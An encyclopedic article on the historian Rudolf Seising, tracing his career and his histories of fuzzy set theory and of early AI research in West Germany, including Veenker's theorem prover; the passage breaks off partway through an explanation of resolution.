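# Rudolf Seising: Historian of Fuzzy Logic and of Artificial Intelligence in Germany

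## Career from mathematics in Bochum to the Deutsches Museum

Rudolf Seising (born 1961) is a German historian and philosopher of science who works at the research institute of the Deutsches Museum, the museum of science and technology in Munich. Much of his writing concerns the history of fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics in which a thing can partly belong to a set. His book *The Fuzzification of Systems* (2007) is a history of the theory. More recently he has studied the history of artificial intelligence in West Germany, and he led the museum's IGGI project on that subject.

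The Deutsche Biographie's entry *Seising, Rudolf* gives little beyond his year of birth, but the Deutsches Museum publishes his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), which dates his career to the month. Seising has held posts in faculties of philosophy, computer science, social sciences, medicine, history, and biology and pharmacy. He used fuzzy sets as an engineering tool for some years before he wrote their history.

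### Mathematics, philosophy and quantum probability

Seising studied at the Ruhr University Bochum from 1980 to 1986. He trained to teach mathematics and physics in schools, and also studied mathematics with a minor in philosophy for the Diplom, a German degree roughly equal to a master's. His Diplom thesis of November 1986, written under the mathematician Sergio Albeverio, dealt with white noise calculus and non-standard analysis. White noise is an idealised random signal whose value at each instant is independent of its value at every other. White noise calculus provides rules for computing with this signal, which no ordinary function can describe. Non-standard analysis adds infinitely small numbers to the ordinary number line without contradiction and provides rules for computing with them. In August 1987 Seising passed the first state examination for teachers.

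By then he had already moved to philosophy. From November 1986 to November 1988 he worked in Michael Drieschner's natural philosophy group at Bochum on philosophical problems of quantum mechanics and probability. He was a *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter* (research associate), a salaried academic below the rank of professor.

The same problems became the subject of his doctorate in logic and philosophy of science, which he did not receive from the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) until August 1995. Quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of measurement results, and these do not fit classical probability theory because some pairs of quantities, such as the position and momentum of a particle, have no joint probability distribution of the ordinary kind. Peter Lang published the dissertation in 1996 as *Probabilistische Strukturen in der Quantenmechanik* ("Probabilistic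 Structures in Quantum Mechanics"). The supervisor, Wolfgang Balzer, belongs to the structuralist school, which describes a scientific theory as a family of mathematical structures rather than a list of statements. Seising kept an interest in this approach, and his *Publikationen* (2025), the museum's list of his writings, includes a 2007 conference paper with "A Structuralist View including Fuzzy Sets" in its title.

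### Fuzzy sets as a tool for computer networks

Seising worked on quantum mechanics outside his job. From December 1988 to November 1995 he was a research associate in computer science at the Bundeswehr University Munich, a university of the German armed forces. In Fritz Lehmann's institute there, he worked on operating systems, computer networks and ways of modelling uncertainty.

The first tool was again probability. Between 1990 and 1993 Seising, Lehmann and Ellen Walther-Klaus published papers on learning in communication networks, several of them about Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by conditional probabilities, so that evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. In network management, it can help trace an alarm to the component that probably failed. Two of the 1990 titles concern the philosophical question of whether the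 probabilities in such a diagram are objective frequencies or someone's degrees of belief, an unusual topic for the proceedings of a simulation conference.

In 1994 the titles change and fuzzy sets appear. The electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh had introduced them in 1965. An ordinary set sorts things into members and non-members, which amounts to giving each thing the number 1 or 0. A fuzzy set lets the number lie anywhere between. Formally, a fuzzy set *A* on a collection *X* is a function μ that assigns to each *x* in *X* a degree of membership μ(*x*) from 0 to 1. Zadeh's basic rules for combining degrees are short:

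- "not *A*" has the degree 1 − μ(*x*);
- "*A* and *B*" has the smaller of the two degrees;
- "*A* or *B*" has the larger.

If someone is tall to degree 0.7, they are "not tall" to degree 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. They are "tall and not tall" to degree 0.3, the smaller of the two degrees. In classical logic this is a contradiction and gets 0 for everybody. They are "tall or not tall" to degree 0.7, the larger of the two, where classical logic gives 1. The value for "tall and not tall" depends on the rule for "and". Multiplying the degrees would give 0.21, and some other rules give 0, as in classical logic.

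A degree of membership also differs from a probability. If there is a 0.7 probability that a stranger behind a door is over 1.90 metres tall, we can find out by opening the door. But someone who is tall to degree 0.7 is still only fairly tall after we have measured them to the centimetre.

What use is this in a computer network? One answer concerns routing, the choice of a path for a message through many intermediate stations. The usual method gives each link a number, its "length", and lets an algorithm find the shortest path. Seising was a co-inventor on a Siemens patent, which Arnold, Hellendoorn and colleagues (1998), in *Communication arrangement and method*, present as a cure for a weakness in that method: existing strategies computed the length from a single quantity, such as the delay, and so ignored others, such as the cost, that also matter to whoever runs the network. (The German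 filing dates from 3 August 1995, the day after Seising's doctorate.)

The invention computes a link's length in two rounds of fuzzy rules. It starts from measurements in three categories: performance (capacity, cost and transmission time), time behaviour (the delay between two nodes and how fast it is changing) and dependability (of the connection, the nodes and the data packets). Membership functions turn each measurement into degrees, so that a link might count as cheap to degree 0.8 and as having high capacity to degree 0.6. A set of if-then rules then rates the link in each category. A rule might be "if the link is cheap and has high capacity, its performance is good"; with these invented figures and the minimum for "and", it would support "good" to degree 0.6. A main rule set combines the three category ratings in pairs, such as performance with dependability, and produces one weight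 for the link. The ordinary shortest-path algorithm then uses the link weights to find the route.

In their patent, Arnold and colleagues claim that their method makes several such measures usable together "for the first time". This claim deserves some caution because patents are written to establish novelty. *Fuzzy routing* (Arnold, Hellendoorn, Seising and colleagues, 1997) is more modest. It describes a general tendency in the preceding years to take in more parameters by non-analytic methods, where most older strategies could handle only one or two, and presents fuzzy logic as an excellent heuristic for this purpose. One of its two examples uses the explicit information in routing tables, and the other uses the experience and rules of thumb available in a distributed network.

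The second application was load control in networks using Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), a 1990s broadband technology that split all traffic into small cells of equal size. Such a network must accept a new connection only if it can do so without disrupting existing ones, and then check that each connection sends no more than agreed. Hellendoorn, Seising, Metternich and colleagues (1997), in *Verkehrslastregelung in ATM-Netzwerken mit Fuzzy-Methoden*, built fuzzy controllers for both tasks. Their evidence of success was simulation results and heuristic assessments, which are weaker evidence than a trial on a working network.

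Seising's publication list includes eleven papers, chapters and reports on fuzzy methods in networks, published between 1994 and 1999. Seven of them appeared after he had left computer science.

### History of science, Berkeley and Vienna

In December 1995 Seising moved to another faculty of the Bundeswehr University to join the historian of science Ivo Schneider. After a few months as a research associate he became a *Hochschulassistent*, a fixed-term post for scholars preparing to qualify as professors, and stayed until April 2002. He continued to work on fuzzy sets, which gradually became his object of study. In 1999 he edited a volume on fuzzy theory and probability theory, and presented a paper to the German society for the history of medicine, science and technology on whether fuzzy set theory represents a paradigm change. In the summers of 2000, 2001 and 2002 he was a visiting scholar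 at the history of science office of the University of California, Berkeley, the university where Zadeh worked. He returned for shorter research visits in 2013 and 2015.

From April 2002 to April 2008, Seising worked in Vienna in a group that built medical expert systems, which are programs that store specialist knowledge, typically as if-then rules, and draw conclusions from it. His employer changed in January 2004, when the medical faculty split from the University of Vienna to become a separate university, but the work continued much as before. Seising lists joint papers on two practical projects: POTexpert, a system to support decisions about surgery for Parkinson's patients, and RHEUMexpertWeb, a diagnostic aid for general practitioners. He also did historical work, including two exhibition posters on CADIAG, the institute's own series of diagnosis programs.

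Fuzzy sets suit medicine rather well because doctors constantly use words that come in degrees. The title of one 2006 article translates as "Perfectly healthy, slightly unwell, very ill". Seising also published on the origins of fuzzy set theory under a Vienna affiliation. *1965 – Zadeh Begins*, a workshop paper for the fortieth anniversary of fuzzy sets, lists the institute for medical expert systems there.

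### Habilitation, Privatdozent and acting professor

During his years in Vienna, Seising completed his Habilitation in the history of the natural sciences at LMU Munich, on 9 June 2004. The Habilitation is a second, larger qualification after the doctorate. It certifies a scholar's ability to teach a subject independently and was traditionally the usual route to a professorship in Germany. Since 7 February 2005 Seising has also held the title of *Privatdozent* (PD) at LMU, which is granted separately and gives him the right to teach his subject there. The title does not in itself bring a chair or a salaried position.

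An acting professor, in German a *Professurvertreter*, does a professor's work while the chair is vacant or its holder is away. The appointment usually runs by the semester, from April to September or from October to March, and ends without any claim to the post. Seising held five such appointments, four at Jena and one at LMU, which add up to nearly four years. Between them came research stays in Spain and then at the museum, so that the decade from 2008 looks like this in Seising's CV:

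| Dates | Position | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| April–September 2008 | Acting professor | University of Jena |
| January–September 2009 | Visiting researcher | European Centre for Soft Computing, Mieres |
| October 2009–March 2010 | Acting professor | LMU Munich |
| April–December 2010 | Visiting researcher | European Centre for Soft Computing, Mieres |
| January 2011–March 2014 | Adjoint researcher | European Centre for Soft Computing, Mieres |
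| April–August 2014 | Acting professor | University of Jena |
| September–October 2014 | Adjoint researcher | European Centre for Soft Computing, Mieres |
| October 2014–September 2016 | Acting professor | University of Jena |
| October–December 2016 | Visiting researcher | Deutsches Museum, Munich |
| January–October 2017 | Senior research fellow | Deutsches Museum, Munich |
| April–September 2017 | Acting professor | University of Jena |
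| From October 2017 | Research associate | Deutsches Museum, Munich |

Short biographies can easily confuse these details. *Rudolf Seising*, an undated speaker's page on IEEE.tv, the video service of the engineers' association IEEE, equates the habilitation with the title PD ("the habilitation degree (PD)") and describes Seising as "currently acting as a professor" at Jena while also with the museum. He held both positions at once only from April to September 2017. A reader who misses the word "acting" could think that Seising holds the Jena chair.

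In February 2014 the Bavarian education ministry made Seising an examiner in the history of mathematics for the first state examination for grammar-school teachers. He had passed a similar teachers' examination himself in Bochum twenty-six years earlier.

### The European Centre for Soft Computing

For about a decade, the town of Mieres in Asturias, northern Spain, had a research centre for soft computing. Zadeh coined this term in 1991. It covers fuzzy methods, neural networks and evolutionary algorithms, which tolerate imprecision, whereas conventional computing requires exact values. According to Sanz Merino's *El compromiso de los expertos con un futuro de tecnologías inteligentes socialmente sensibles* (2008), the Centre started in February 2006 and was the only one in Europe dedicated to the field. A private foundation ran it, but much of the initial funding was public. *Números como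 la vida misma* (2008), an article from the Spanish science news agency SINC, lists the regional government, the Spanish industry ministry and the savings bank Cajastur as funders, and puts the staff at more than twenty researchers.

The Centre did basic research and contract work for companies. In one project, Óscar Cordón's group matched a skull against a photograph of a missing person. The Centre's director told SINC that lining up the skull with the angle of the photograph took an expert twenty-four hours and the computer a couple of minutes. Cordón, Damas and colleagues report in *Soft Computing Developments of the Applications of Fuzzy Logic and Evolutionary Algorithms* that the working language was English and about 40 per cent of the researchers came from abroad. Zadeh was the first chairman of the scientific committee, with the Spanish mathematician Enric Trillas as vice-chairman.

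The Centre was an unusual place for a historian of fuzzy sets to work, because some of the people in that history worked there too. Seising wrote and edited with them. In 2013 he published a two-volume homage to Zadeh with Trillas, Claudio Moraga and Settimo Termini, and he later co-edited volumes in honour of Trillas and of Moraga, who were both at the Centre. Being close to these people gave him access to recollections of the field that an outsider would have struggled to get, but it is also a reason to read his history as the work of a friendly colleague.

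The Centre did not last. On 19 May 2016 a commercial court in Oviedo declared the foundation insolvent at its own request, according to a notice in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2016). The order, which was not yet final, opened insolvency proceedings but did not itself dissolve the foundation. The foundation kept control of its assets under an administrator's supervision, and creditors had a month to register their claims. Seising's last term in Mieres had ended about a year and a half earlier.

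### The museum post

Seising came to the Deutsches Museum's research institute for the history of technology and science as a visitor in October 2016 and joined its staff a year later. He is listed there as a *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter* (research associate), the same title he had when he started at Bochum in 1986. He led the IGGI project from October 2019 to December 2023 and took on two further projects in 2024. His CV from January 2025 gives no end date for the post, so he still held it then, but the CV is too old to confirm that he still holds it in late 2026.

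## The case that fuzzy sets grew out of system theory and electrical engineering

In his main book, *Die Fuzzifizierung der Systeme* (2005), Seising traces fuzzy sets to electrical engineering, and in particular to system theory, the mathematical study of how a system's inputs, internal states and outputs depend on one another. One could also place their origin in the history of logic, because logicians had worked with truth values between "true" and "false" since 1920, and philosophers had puzzled over vague words for much longer.

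*The Fuzzification of Systems* (Seising, 2007), the English edition, also covers philosophy, as well as cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. An early chapter discusses the thinkers who anticipated Zadeh. The book then moves from cybernetics through circuit theory and system theory to the first fuzzy sets, and ends with medical diagnosis.

Seising worked from scientific articles, newspapers and letters, but he considers his interviews with Zadeh and other early participants the most important source. He interviewed Zadeh in Zittau, Germany, in September 1999, and at Berkeley in July 2000 and on several days in June 2001. For later papers he also used unpublished documents that Zadeh kept at his office and at home.

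### From filters to systems

Zadeh studied electrical engineering in Tehran, emigrated to the United States during the Second World War, and taught at Columbia University before moving to Berkeley in 1959. Much of his early work was on filters, circuits that let the wanted part of a signal through and block the rest. An ideal low-pass filter would pass every frequency below some limit in full and block every frequency above it, so a graph of its transmission would drop from 1 to 0 in a single step. In real filters the transmission falls gradually. Seising points out that this slope looks like the membership curve of a fuzzy set, though Zadeh did not make this connection in the 1950s.

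At the time, Zadeh was looking for the best filter that could actually be built. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had shown how to use the past of a noisy message to estimate how it will continue. *Fuzziness, Cognition and Cybernetics* (Seising, Tabacchi and colleagues, 2015) describes how Zadeh extended this theory in two ways in 1949. He let the non-random part of a signal be any polynomial, whereas Wiener had allowed only a known function of time. He also replaced the infinitely long past that Wiener had assumed with a finite one.

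An "optimum" filter gives the best approximation to the wanted signal, but engineers must choose a criterion for "best". Zadeh first used statistical criteria. These needed more data than engineers usually had, so in the mid-1950s he turned to minimising a distance between signals, which he treated as points in a mathematical space. By 1958 he had doubts about the search for an optimum itself. In his editorial "What Is Optimal?" he complained that engineers were starting "to make a fetish of optimality", and that they judged a system by one criterion and ignored the others.

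Zadeh made the complaint precise in 1963. Suppose one amplifier is cheaper and another is more accurate. Neither is better on both counts, so they can't be ranked. Zadeh called a system "optimal" if every permitted alternative is inferior or equal to it, and "noninferior" if no permitted alternative is superior to it. If these two amplifiers are the only permitted alternatives, both are noninferior and neither is optimal.

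Zadeh had first used the word "fuzzy" in his work a year earlier, in an article on the move from circuit theory to system theory. In it he described a gap between theorists of living systems and theorists of machines. He reported that some people blamed this gap on conventional mathematics, with its exactly defined points, functions and sets, and thought that biology needed a mathematics of "fuzzy or cloudy quantities" that probability distributions could not describe. Seising notes that Zadeh did not yet know what such a mathematics would look like.

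This article is probably the best evidence for Seising's case. Zadeh published it two years before he had the idea of a fuzzy set, and it is entirely about system theory. *The webbed emergence of fuzzy sets and computer science education from electrical engineering* (Seising and Tabacchi, 2013) adds Zadeh's recollection that he lost faith in the usual methods between 1961 and 1963, while writing a textbook on system theory with his colleague Charles Desoer. This recollection fits Seising's case well, but Zadeh gave it decades later.

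### The summer of 1964 and the 1965 paper

Zadeh had the idea of fuzzy sets in the summer of 1964, but there are two accounts of where. In the one Seising favours in several papers, it came out of a talk on pattern recognition at the Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Dayton, Ohio. No manuscript of the talk survives, and in the interviews Zadeh would neither confirm nor rule out that he had presented fuzzy sets there. Zadeh gave the other account in a 2011 memoir that Seising and Tabacchi quote. He was staying at his parents' apartment in New York in July when someone cancelled a dinner, and he spent the evening thinking about classes without sharp boundaries. Both accounts could be true, since the idea may have developed over a few weeks and in both places. But Zadeh wrote the memoir 47 years later, and the Dayton account is partly Seising's reconstruction.

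In October 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, issued a memorandum called "Abstraction and Pattern Classification" under the names of Richard Bellman, Robert Kalaba and Zadeh. According to Seising, Zadeh wrote it alone, and it contains the first definition of a fuzzy set in a scientific text. In November Zadeh submitted his famous article "Fuzzy Sets" to the journal *Information and Control*, which published it in June 1965.

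Seising reads one passage in that article as a trace of the old filter work. In it, Zadeh compares each degree of membership to a sieve with holes of that size. If one sieve sits behind another, only grains that fit the smaller holes get through both, which matches taking the smaller degree for "and". If the sieves sit side by side, a grain can use the larger holes, which matches taking the larger degree for "or". Zadeh added that engineers could work out bigger networks of sieves with the techniques they already used for switching circuits. Seising's reading is plausible because a sieve is a kind of filter, but a teacher of engineers might also have picked the comparison because it is clear.

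A conference talk that Zadeh gave in Brooklyn in April 1965 is more direct evidence, because he introduced fuzzy sets there under the title "A New View on System Theory". He defined a *fuzzy system* as one whose input, output or state, or any combination of these, ranges over fuzzy sets. His examples of classes without sharp boundaries included bald men, numbers much larger than 10, and adaptive systems, a term he had tried and failed to define by conventional means.

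### First uses up to the 1970s

Fuzzy sets later became famous for their use in controlling washing machines and other appliances. Seising (2011), in *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages and the Linguistic Approach of Meaning*, shows that nobody expected this in the first decade. Zadeh hoped they would be used in future computers and in fields such as psychology, economics and philosophy, where exact description fails. Although his theory came from engineering, he looked to these fields because the problem he started from was complexity, and he thought living systems were far more complex than man-made ones.

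Zadeh and others then replaced ordinary sets with fuzzy ones in one area of mathematics after another, steps that Seising calls "fuzzifications". In 1968 Zadeh proposed fuzzy algorithms, with instructions such as "if *x* is large, increase *y* by several units", and compared them to recipes. Soon afterwards he treated the meaning of a word like "red" as a fuzzy set of objects. Joseph Goguen, a mathematician at Berkeley, generalised the degrees of membership so that they no longer had to be numbers.

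Fuzzy relations show how such a step works. A fuzzy relation can hold between two things to a degree, rather than only completely or not at all. To combine two of these relations, Zadeh rated each path by its weaker link and then took the highest rating. Suppose a patient has a fever to degree 0.8 and a cough to degree 0.4, and that fever points to influenza to degree 0.6 and a cough to degree 0.9 (all four figures are invented). The path through fever is rated 0.6 and the path through the cough 0.4, so the patient is linked to influenza to degree 0.6. Medical diagnosis is one of the early applications that Seising covers in detail, and he had worked on diagnostic systems himself in Vienna.

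The use of fuzzy sets in industrial control came from London, where Ebrahim Mamdani and his student Sedrak Assilian controlled a small steam engine with Zadeh's fuzzy if-then rules. They published the experiment in 1975, and trials in steelmaking and ore processing followed within about a year. Seising sees the steam engine as the start of the later "fuzzy boom", which for years pushed into the background Zadeh's hopes that fuzzy sets would be used in the humanities and social sciences.

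### Computer science at Berkeley

Zadeh had the idea of fuzzy sets while he was chairman of electrical engineering at Berkeley, a post he took in 1963 and held for five years. In their 2013 paper, Seising and Tabacchi link the job to the idea, drawing partly on the manuscript of a 1992 after-dinner talk that they found among Zadeh's papers.

Zadeh recalled in the talk that his first act as chairman was a memo asking the faculty to give computer science the highest priority. Some influential colleagues objected strongly, but he eventually got his way, and the department changed its name to Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences. Berkeley ended up with computer science in two places, a separate department in the College of Letters and Science and a programme within the engineering department. The two overlapped, and Zadeh said they differed mainly in how much they emphasised each subject.

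In 1968 Zadeh applied his theory to this muddle by describing computer science as a fuzzy set of subjects, with a table of their degrees of membership. Programming languages had a degree of 1, automata theory 0.8 and mathematical logic 0.6. He added that automata theory could belong to system theory to the same degree, because a high degree in one field does not lower the degree in another. He called the numbers his subjective assessment of the consensus at the time.

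Seising and Tabacchi conclude that the origins of computer science and of fuzzy set theory were "interlinked". The table is good evidence that Zadeh used fuzzy sets to think about his department's problem. It is weaker evidence that the problem influenced fuzzy sets, since he drew up the table four years after inventing them. The remaining evidence is the overlap in time and Zadeh's remark that he kept thinking about unsharp class boundaries while he was chairman.

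### Zadeh and Rosenblatt's perceptron

Seising returned to the Dayton talk in a 2018 article, *The Emergence of Fuzzy Sets in the Decade of the Perceptron*. The perceptron was an early learning machine invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who demonstrated a version with 400 photocells in June 1960. It multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights, added the results and gave a positive answer if the sum reached a threshold. Whenever it misclassified a training example, it changed the weights a little.

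With two inputs, the points at which the sum equals the threshold form a straight line. A single-layer perceptron can therefore learn to tell two classes apart only if a straight line separates them (with more inputs, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limit famous in 1969. One of their examples was "either *x* or *y*, but not both", for which the answer is 1 for the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each group occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them.

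Zadeh had worked on separation as well. A classical theorem guarantees a dividing line for two classes that do not overlap, provided they are convex, meaning roughly that they have no dents. Zadeh thought it much too restrictive to demand that fuzzy classes never overlap, and in the 1965 article he proved a version that allows it. Find the point where the overlap is greatest, taking the smaller of the two degrees at every point, and call that value *M*. The best possible degree of separation is then

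*D* = 1 − *M*.

If two membership curves cross at a height of 0.3 and overlap less everywhere else, one can draw the boundary so that neither class's membership exceeds 0.3 on the wrong side, and *D* is 0.7. Zadeh had in mind cases like handwritten letters, where a hastily written O can be a D to some degree.

Seising makes the strong claim that fuzzy sets arose because of research on pattern recognition in the perceptron years. The title of the RAND memorandum and the separation theorem both support a link with pattern recognition in general, but the link with Rosenblatt's perceptron is weaker. Zadeh's doctoral student Chin-Liang Chang extended to fuzzy sets the proof that a perceptron's training ends, but his manuscript dates from December 1966, when the theory was already two years old.

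### The rival claims of logic and vagueness

Several people had come close to fuzzy sets earlier. In 1937 the philosopher Max Black proposed measuring the vagueness of a word by how consistently people use it. If 70 observers call an object a chair and 30 do not, the ratio is 70 to 30, or about 2.3. Black defined the "consistency of application" as the limit of this ratio as the numbers of observers and judgements increase. The curve he drew from such ratios resembles a membership curve, but it shows how people use a word, and its values can exceed 1.

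Karl Menger, a Viennese geometer who had emigrated to the United States, started from a puzzle about measurement. *A* may be indistinguishable from *B*, and *B* from *C*, even though one can tell *A* from *C*. To solve this, Menger gave each pair a probability of being equal. In 1951 he extended the idea to sets by replacing membership with the probability of membership. He called the result *ensembles flous*, which is now the French term for fuzzy sets.

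Menger thought that Zadeh had restated his idea in "a slightly different terminology". Seising disagrees, saying that Menger missed a difference in meaning, and the mathematics supports Seising. If something belongs to one set with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.5, the probability that it belongs to both can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on how the two are connected. Zadeh takes the minimum, so degrees of 0.6 and 0.5 always give 0.5. Fermüller stresses the same distinction between degrees of truth and degrees of belief in his review of a later history, *Fuzzy Logic and Mathematics*. Logicians nevertheless define "and" in fuzzy logic with triangular norms, a type of rule that Menger introduced for combining his probabilities and that includes Zadeh's minimum.

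A letter Black wrote to Zadeh in June 1967 offers some evidence on whether Zadeh knew these forerunners. Black thanked him for some papers and mentioned his own early article "in case you have not come across it". This suggests that Black saw no sign of his work in what Zadeh had sent, but it doesn't prove that Zadeh had never read him. Seising also discusses Bertrand Russell on vagueness and Ludwig Wittgenstein on concepts with blurred edges, mostly as a comparison of ideas.

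Many-valued logic is a more serious alternative origin for fuzzy sets, and much of the evidence for it comes from Seising's own research. Zadeh wrote in 1950 that engineers would need such logics. In 1956 he spent half a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he attended the logician Stephen Kleene's lectures. "Yes, I learned logic from Steven Kleene!" he told Seising in 2000. Back at Columbia, he assigned two dissertations, one on many-valued logic in switching and one on codes with more than two symbols. In the 1965 article, he noted that degrees between 0 and 1 correspond to a logic with a continuum of truth values.

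Radim Bělohlávek, Joseph Dauben and George Klir published the main later history in 2017. According to Fermüller, their prehistory of fuzzy logic deals mainly with many-valued logics and other challenges to the rule that every statement is either true or false. The two histories differ partly because Seising traces how Zadeh came to write one paper, while Bělohlávek and his co-authors trace an idea. The documents on Zadeh support an origin in engineering, since he wanted many-valued logic for circuits and codes and presented his invention to system theorists. But the idea could also develop without system theory. Abraham Kaplan and Hermann Schott had already published a calculus of classes with degrees of membership in 1951, and in 1965 the East Berlin logician Dieter Klaua published a many-valued set theory without using filter theory.

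### What reviewers made of the book

Before he co-wrote his own book, Bělohlávek reviewed Seising's in *Mathematical Reviews* in 2009. He called it a valuable contribution that provides "a lot of historical data, references, and figures", patiently collected over the years. This praises the collected material more than the thesis. G. Trajkovski highly recommended the book in the library journal *CHOICE* in January 2008, describing it as both a scientific text and a biography of Zadeh.

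The reviewer for the mathematics database zbMATH found *The Fuzzification of Systems* (2007) penetrating and well documented, with a bibliography of 743 items, but had a small reservation about its "highly biographical character concentrated upon L. A. Zadeh". The reservation matters for the argument because a historian who focuses on Zadeh will tend to place the origin of fuzzy sets wherever Zadeh was working. Peckhaus (2010) also reviewed the book for *Isis*, a leading journal in the history of science.

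### The edited volumes and the price of closeness

Between 2009 and 2013 Seising edited five volumes in the same Springer series as the English edition of his book. The list of Seising's publications shows how they divide the ground:

- *Views on Fuzzy Sets and Systems from Different Perspectives* (2009) is for philosophy, logic and applications, and its subtitle also promises criticisms. Seising wrote on fuzzy sets and the philosophy of science.
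- *Soft Computing in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2012), edited with Veronica Sanz, brings computing researchers together with philosophers, historians, sociologists and economists. These are the fields in which Zadeh had first expected his theory to be useful.
- *On Fuzziness* (two volumes, 2013) collects recollections and opinions from people in the field, in honour of Zadeh.
- *Fuzziness and Medicine* (2013), edited with Marco Tabacchi, is a companion to a handbook on the philosophy of medicine by Kazem Sadegh-Zadeh (not to be confused with Lotfi Zadeh).

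*On Fuzziness* shows best how close Seising was to his subject. In it, Seising, Trillas and colleagues (2013) reprint the letter they sent to more than 500 scientists to invite contributions. They asked for about five non-technical pages on how each person had come to fuzzy sets, with old photographs if possible. They also invited critics, because the history would otherwise "remain incomplete", and said they wanted no papers "glorifying" Zadeh.

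The book is still a homage. In their foreword, the editors rank fuzziness with computation, information and complexity among the really new concepts in recent science, and they end their account of the book by wishing Zadeh a long life. Ronald Yager, a leading researcher in the field, writes in another foreword that he first thought of a "social network" with Zadeh at the centre. Seising belonged to that network, and in 2015 he also co-edited a volume for the seventieth birthday of Settimo Termini, one of his fellow editors on *On Fuzziness*.

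This closeness brought Seising documents as well as recollections. Contributors to *On Fuzziness* searched their attics and cellars for photographs that no archive held, and Black's letter was in Zadeh's private papers. The disadvantage is that Zadeh was the hero of the story, its chief witness, the keeper of many of the documents and a supporter of the research, whom Seising and Tabacchi thank for his help. Anyone can check the 1962 article and the RAND memorandum, but Seising had to rely mainly on Zadeh's own account of the evening in New York and of how much Kleene's lectures meant to him.

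## The IGGI project and the many origins of AI in West Germany

Seising wanted IGGI, the museum's project on AI in West Germany, to fill a gap in the literature. Most histories of AI concentrate on the United States and Britain, and many were written by participants in the events. For West Germany there were a few survey articles by participants and one study from outside the field, Petra Ahrweiler's 1995 dissertation in the sociology of science. Seising (2023), in *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, finds the dissertation valuable but says it lacks the technical side: what the researchers disagreed about, which approaches failed, and how the branches of AI influenced one another. Dinah Pfau, who worked on the project, adds in the same volume that Ahrweiler stays very close to what her interviewees told her.

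The team particularly wanted to know why West German universities rejected AI for years before it became a well-funded part of computer science.

### Five fields and 46 interviews

The federal research ministry paid for the project from October 2019 to December 2023, and five researchers each took one field. Florian Müller studied language and Pfau studied images. Jakob Tschandl studied expert systems, and Helen Piel studied cognitive science, which treats thinking and perception as information processing. Seising led the project and wrote the part on automated theorem proving.

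The team used existing literature, archives and oral history in the form of recorded interviews with participants. *IGGI*, the project's final report (Seising and Piel 2024), counts 46 interviews with AI researchers. The interviews contained memories that rarely or never appear in written sources, and the team could check these memories against the literature and the files.

A meeting at the Chiemsee, a Bavarian lake, shows why this was necessary. Wolfgang Bibel, a pioneer of automated theorem proving in Munich, told Ahrweiler that a few people doing "something like AI" met there in 1969, perhaps for the first time in Germany. Seising reports that apparently no archive has a record of the meeting, and he doubts it did much to establish the field.

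Seising mentioned the idea for the project to Bibel during an interview in 2018. Bibel and Jörg Siekmann, another pioneer of theorem proving, both supported the application. Both men are also subjects of Seising's part of the project, so he was writing about people who had helped him, as he had with Zadeh.

The project's full name, "Ingenieur-Geist und Geistes-Ingenieure", is a play on words, translated on its web page, the Deutsches Museum's *IGGI*, as "the engineering spirit and engineers of mind". The name goes back to the Munich computer scientist Friedrich Ludwig Bauer, who tried in 1974 to define what kind of subject computer science was. Bauer thought it was engineering because it builds things for use, but also a *Geisteswissenschaft* (literally a "science of the mind", usually the word for the humanities) because programs are immaterial. He therefore called it an "Ingenieur-Geisteswissenschaft"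 or, if one preferred, the other way round. Bauer was also one of AI's best-known critics and fiercely opposed it as a university subject.

### Gerd Veenker's first prover

Seising's chapter in the 2023 volume is about Gerd Veenker (1936–1996), a mathematician who began writing programs to prove theorems as a student in Tübingen. He and a fellow student had permission to use the university's computer, a Siemens 2002 in the astronomy institute. According to Seising, Veenker's 1963 Diplom thesis was the first academic work on automated theorem proving in Germany.

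The thesis describes Veenker's decision procedure for propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "not" and "if". A decision procedure is a method that always finishes and gives the correct yes or no, here to the question of whether a formula is true regardless of which of its parts are true. For example, the formula "if *p*, and *p* implies *q*, then *q*" has four cases, because *p* and *q* can each be true or false. In logic, "*p* implies *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false.

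| *p* | *q* | *p* implies *q* | *p*, and *p* implies *q* | whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

The whole formula is true in every row, so it is a law of logic. Such a table can show whether any formula of this kind is a law of logic, but each additional letter doubles the number of rows, so ten letters need 1,024.

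Veenker reversed the procedure: his program assumed that the formula was false and worked out which of its parts would then have to be true or false. The formula above can be false only if *q* is false while *p* and "*p* implies *q*" are both true. But "*p* implies *q*" can be true only if *p* is false or *q* is true, and both contradict the previous step. So the formula can't be false. In longer formulas the possibilities branch like a tree, and the program saved time by leaving a branch as soon as it met a contradiction.

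Veenker compared his program with American ones on about 200 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The logician Hao Wang's program had taken three minutes, and another American program two. Veenker estimated from samples that his own would take one minute on a computer about ten times slower, and put its advantage at a factor of 20 to 30. He was assessing his own program, but his explanation for the advantage is sound, since the program did not have to work through every row of the table.

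### Why predicate logic allows only a search

Most of mathematics needs a richer language. Predicate logic adds "all" and "some" and can express statements about individual things, such as "for every number there is a larger one". Tables don't work for checking such a statement, because there may be infinitely many things to consider. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide every formula of predicate logic.

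The remaining option is to search for a proof. Every valid formula has one, so a program that searches systematically will eventually find it, but the search may never end if the formula is not valid. So someone whose program has been running for a week can't tell whether it will finish in another minute or run forever.

Some restricted theories remain decidable, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. The American logician Martin Davis wrote a program for this arithmetic in 1954, which Seising considers the first computer program to prove mathematical theorems. Davis later recalled that its great triumph was proving that the sum of two even numbers is even.

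In 1965 John Alan Robinson published a method of search called resolution, which needs only one rule. The program denies what it wants to prove and looks for a contradiction. For the formula in the table, it starts from three statements:

- *p*
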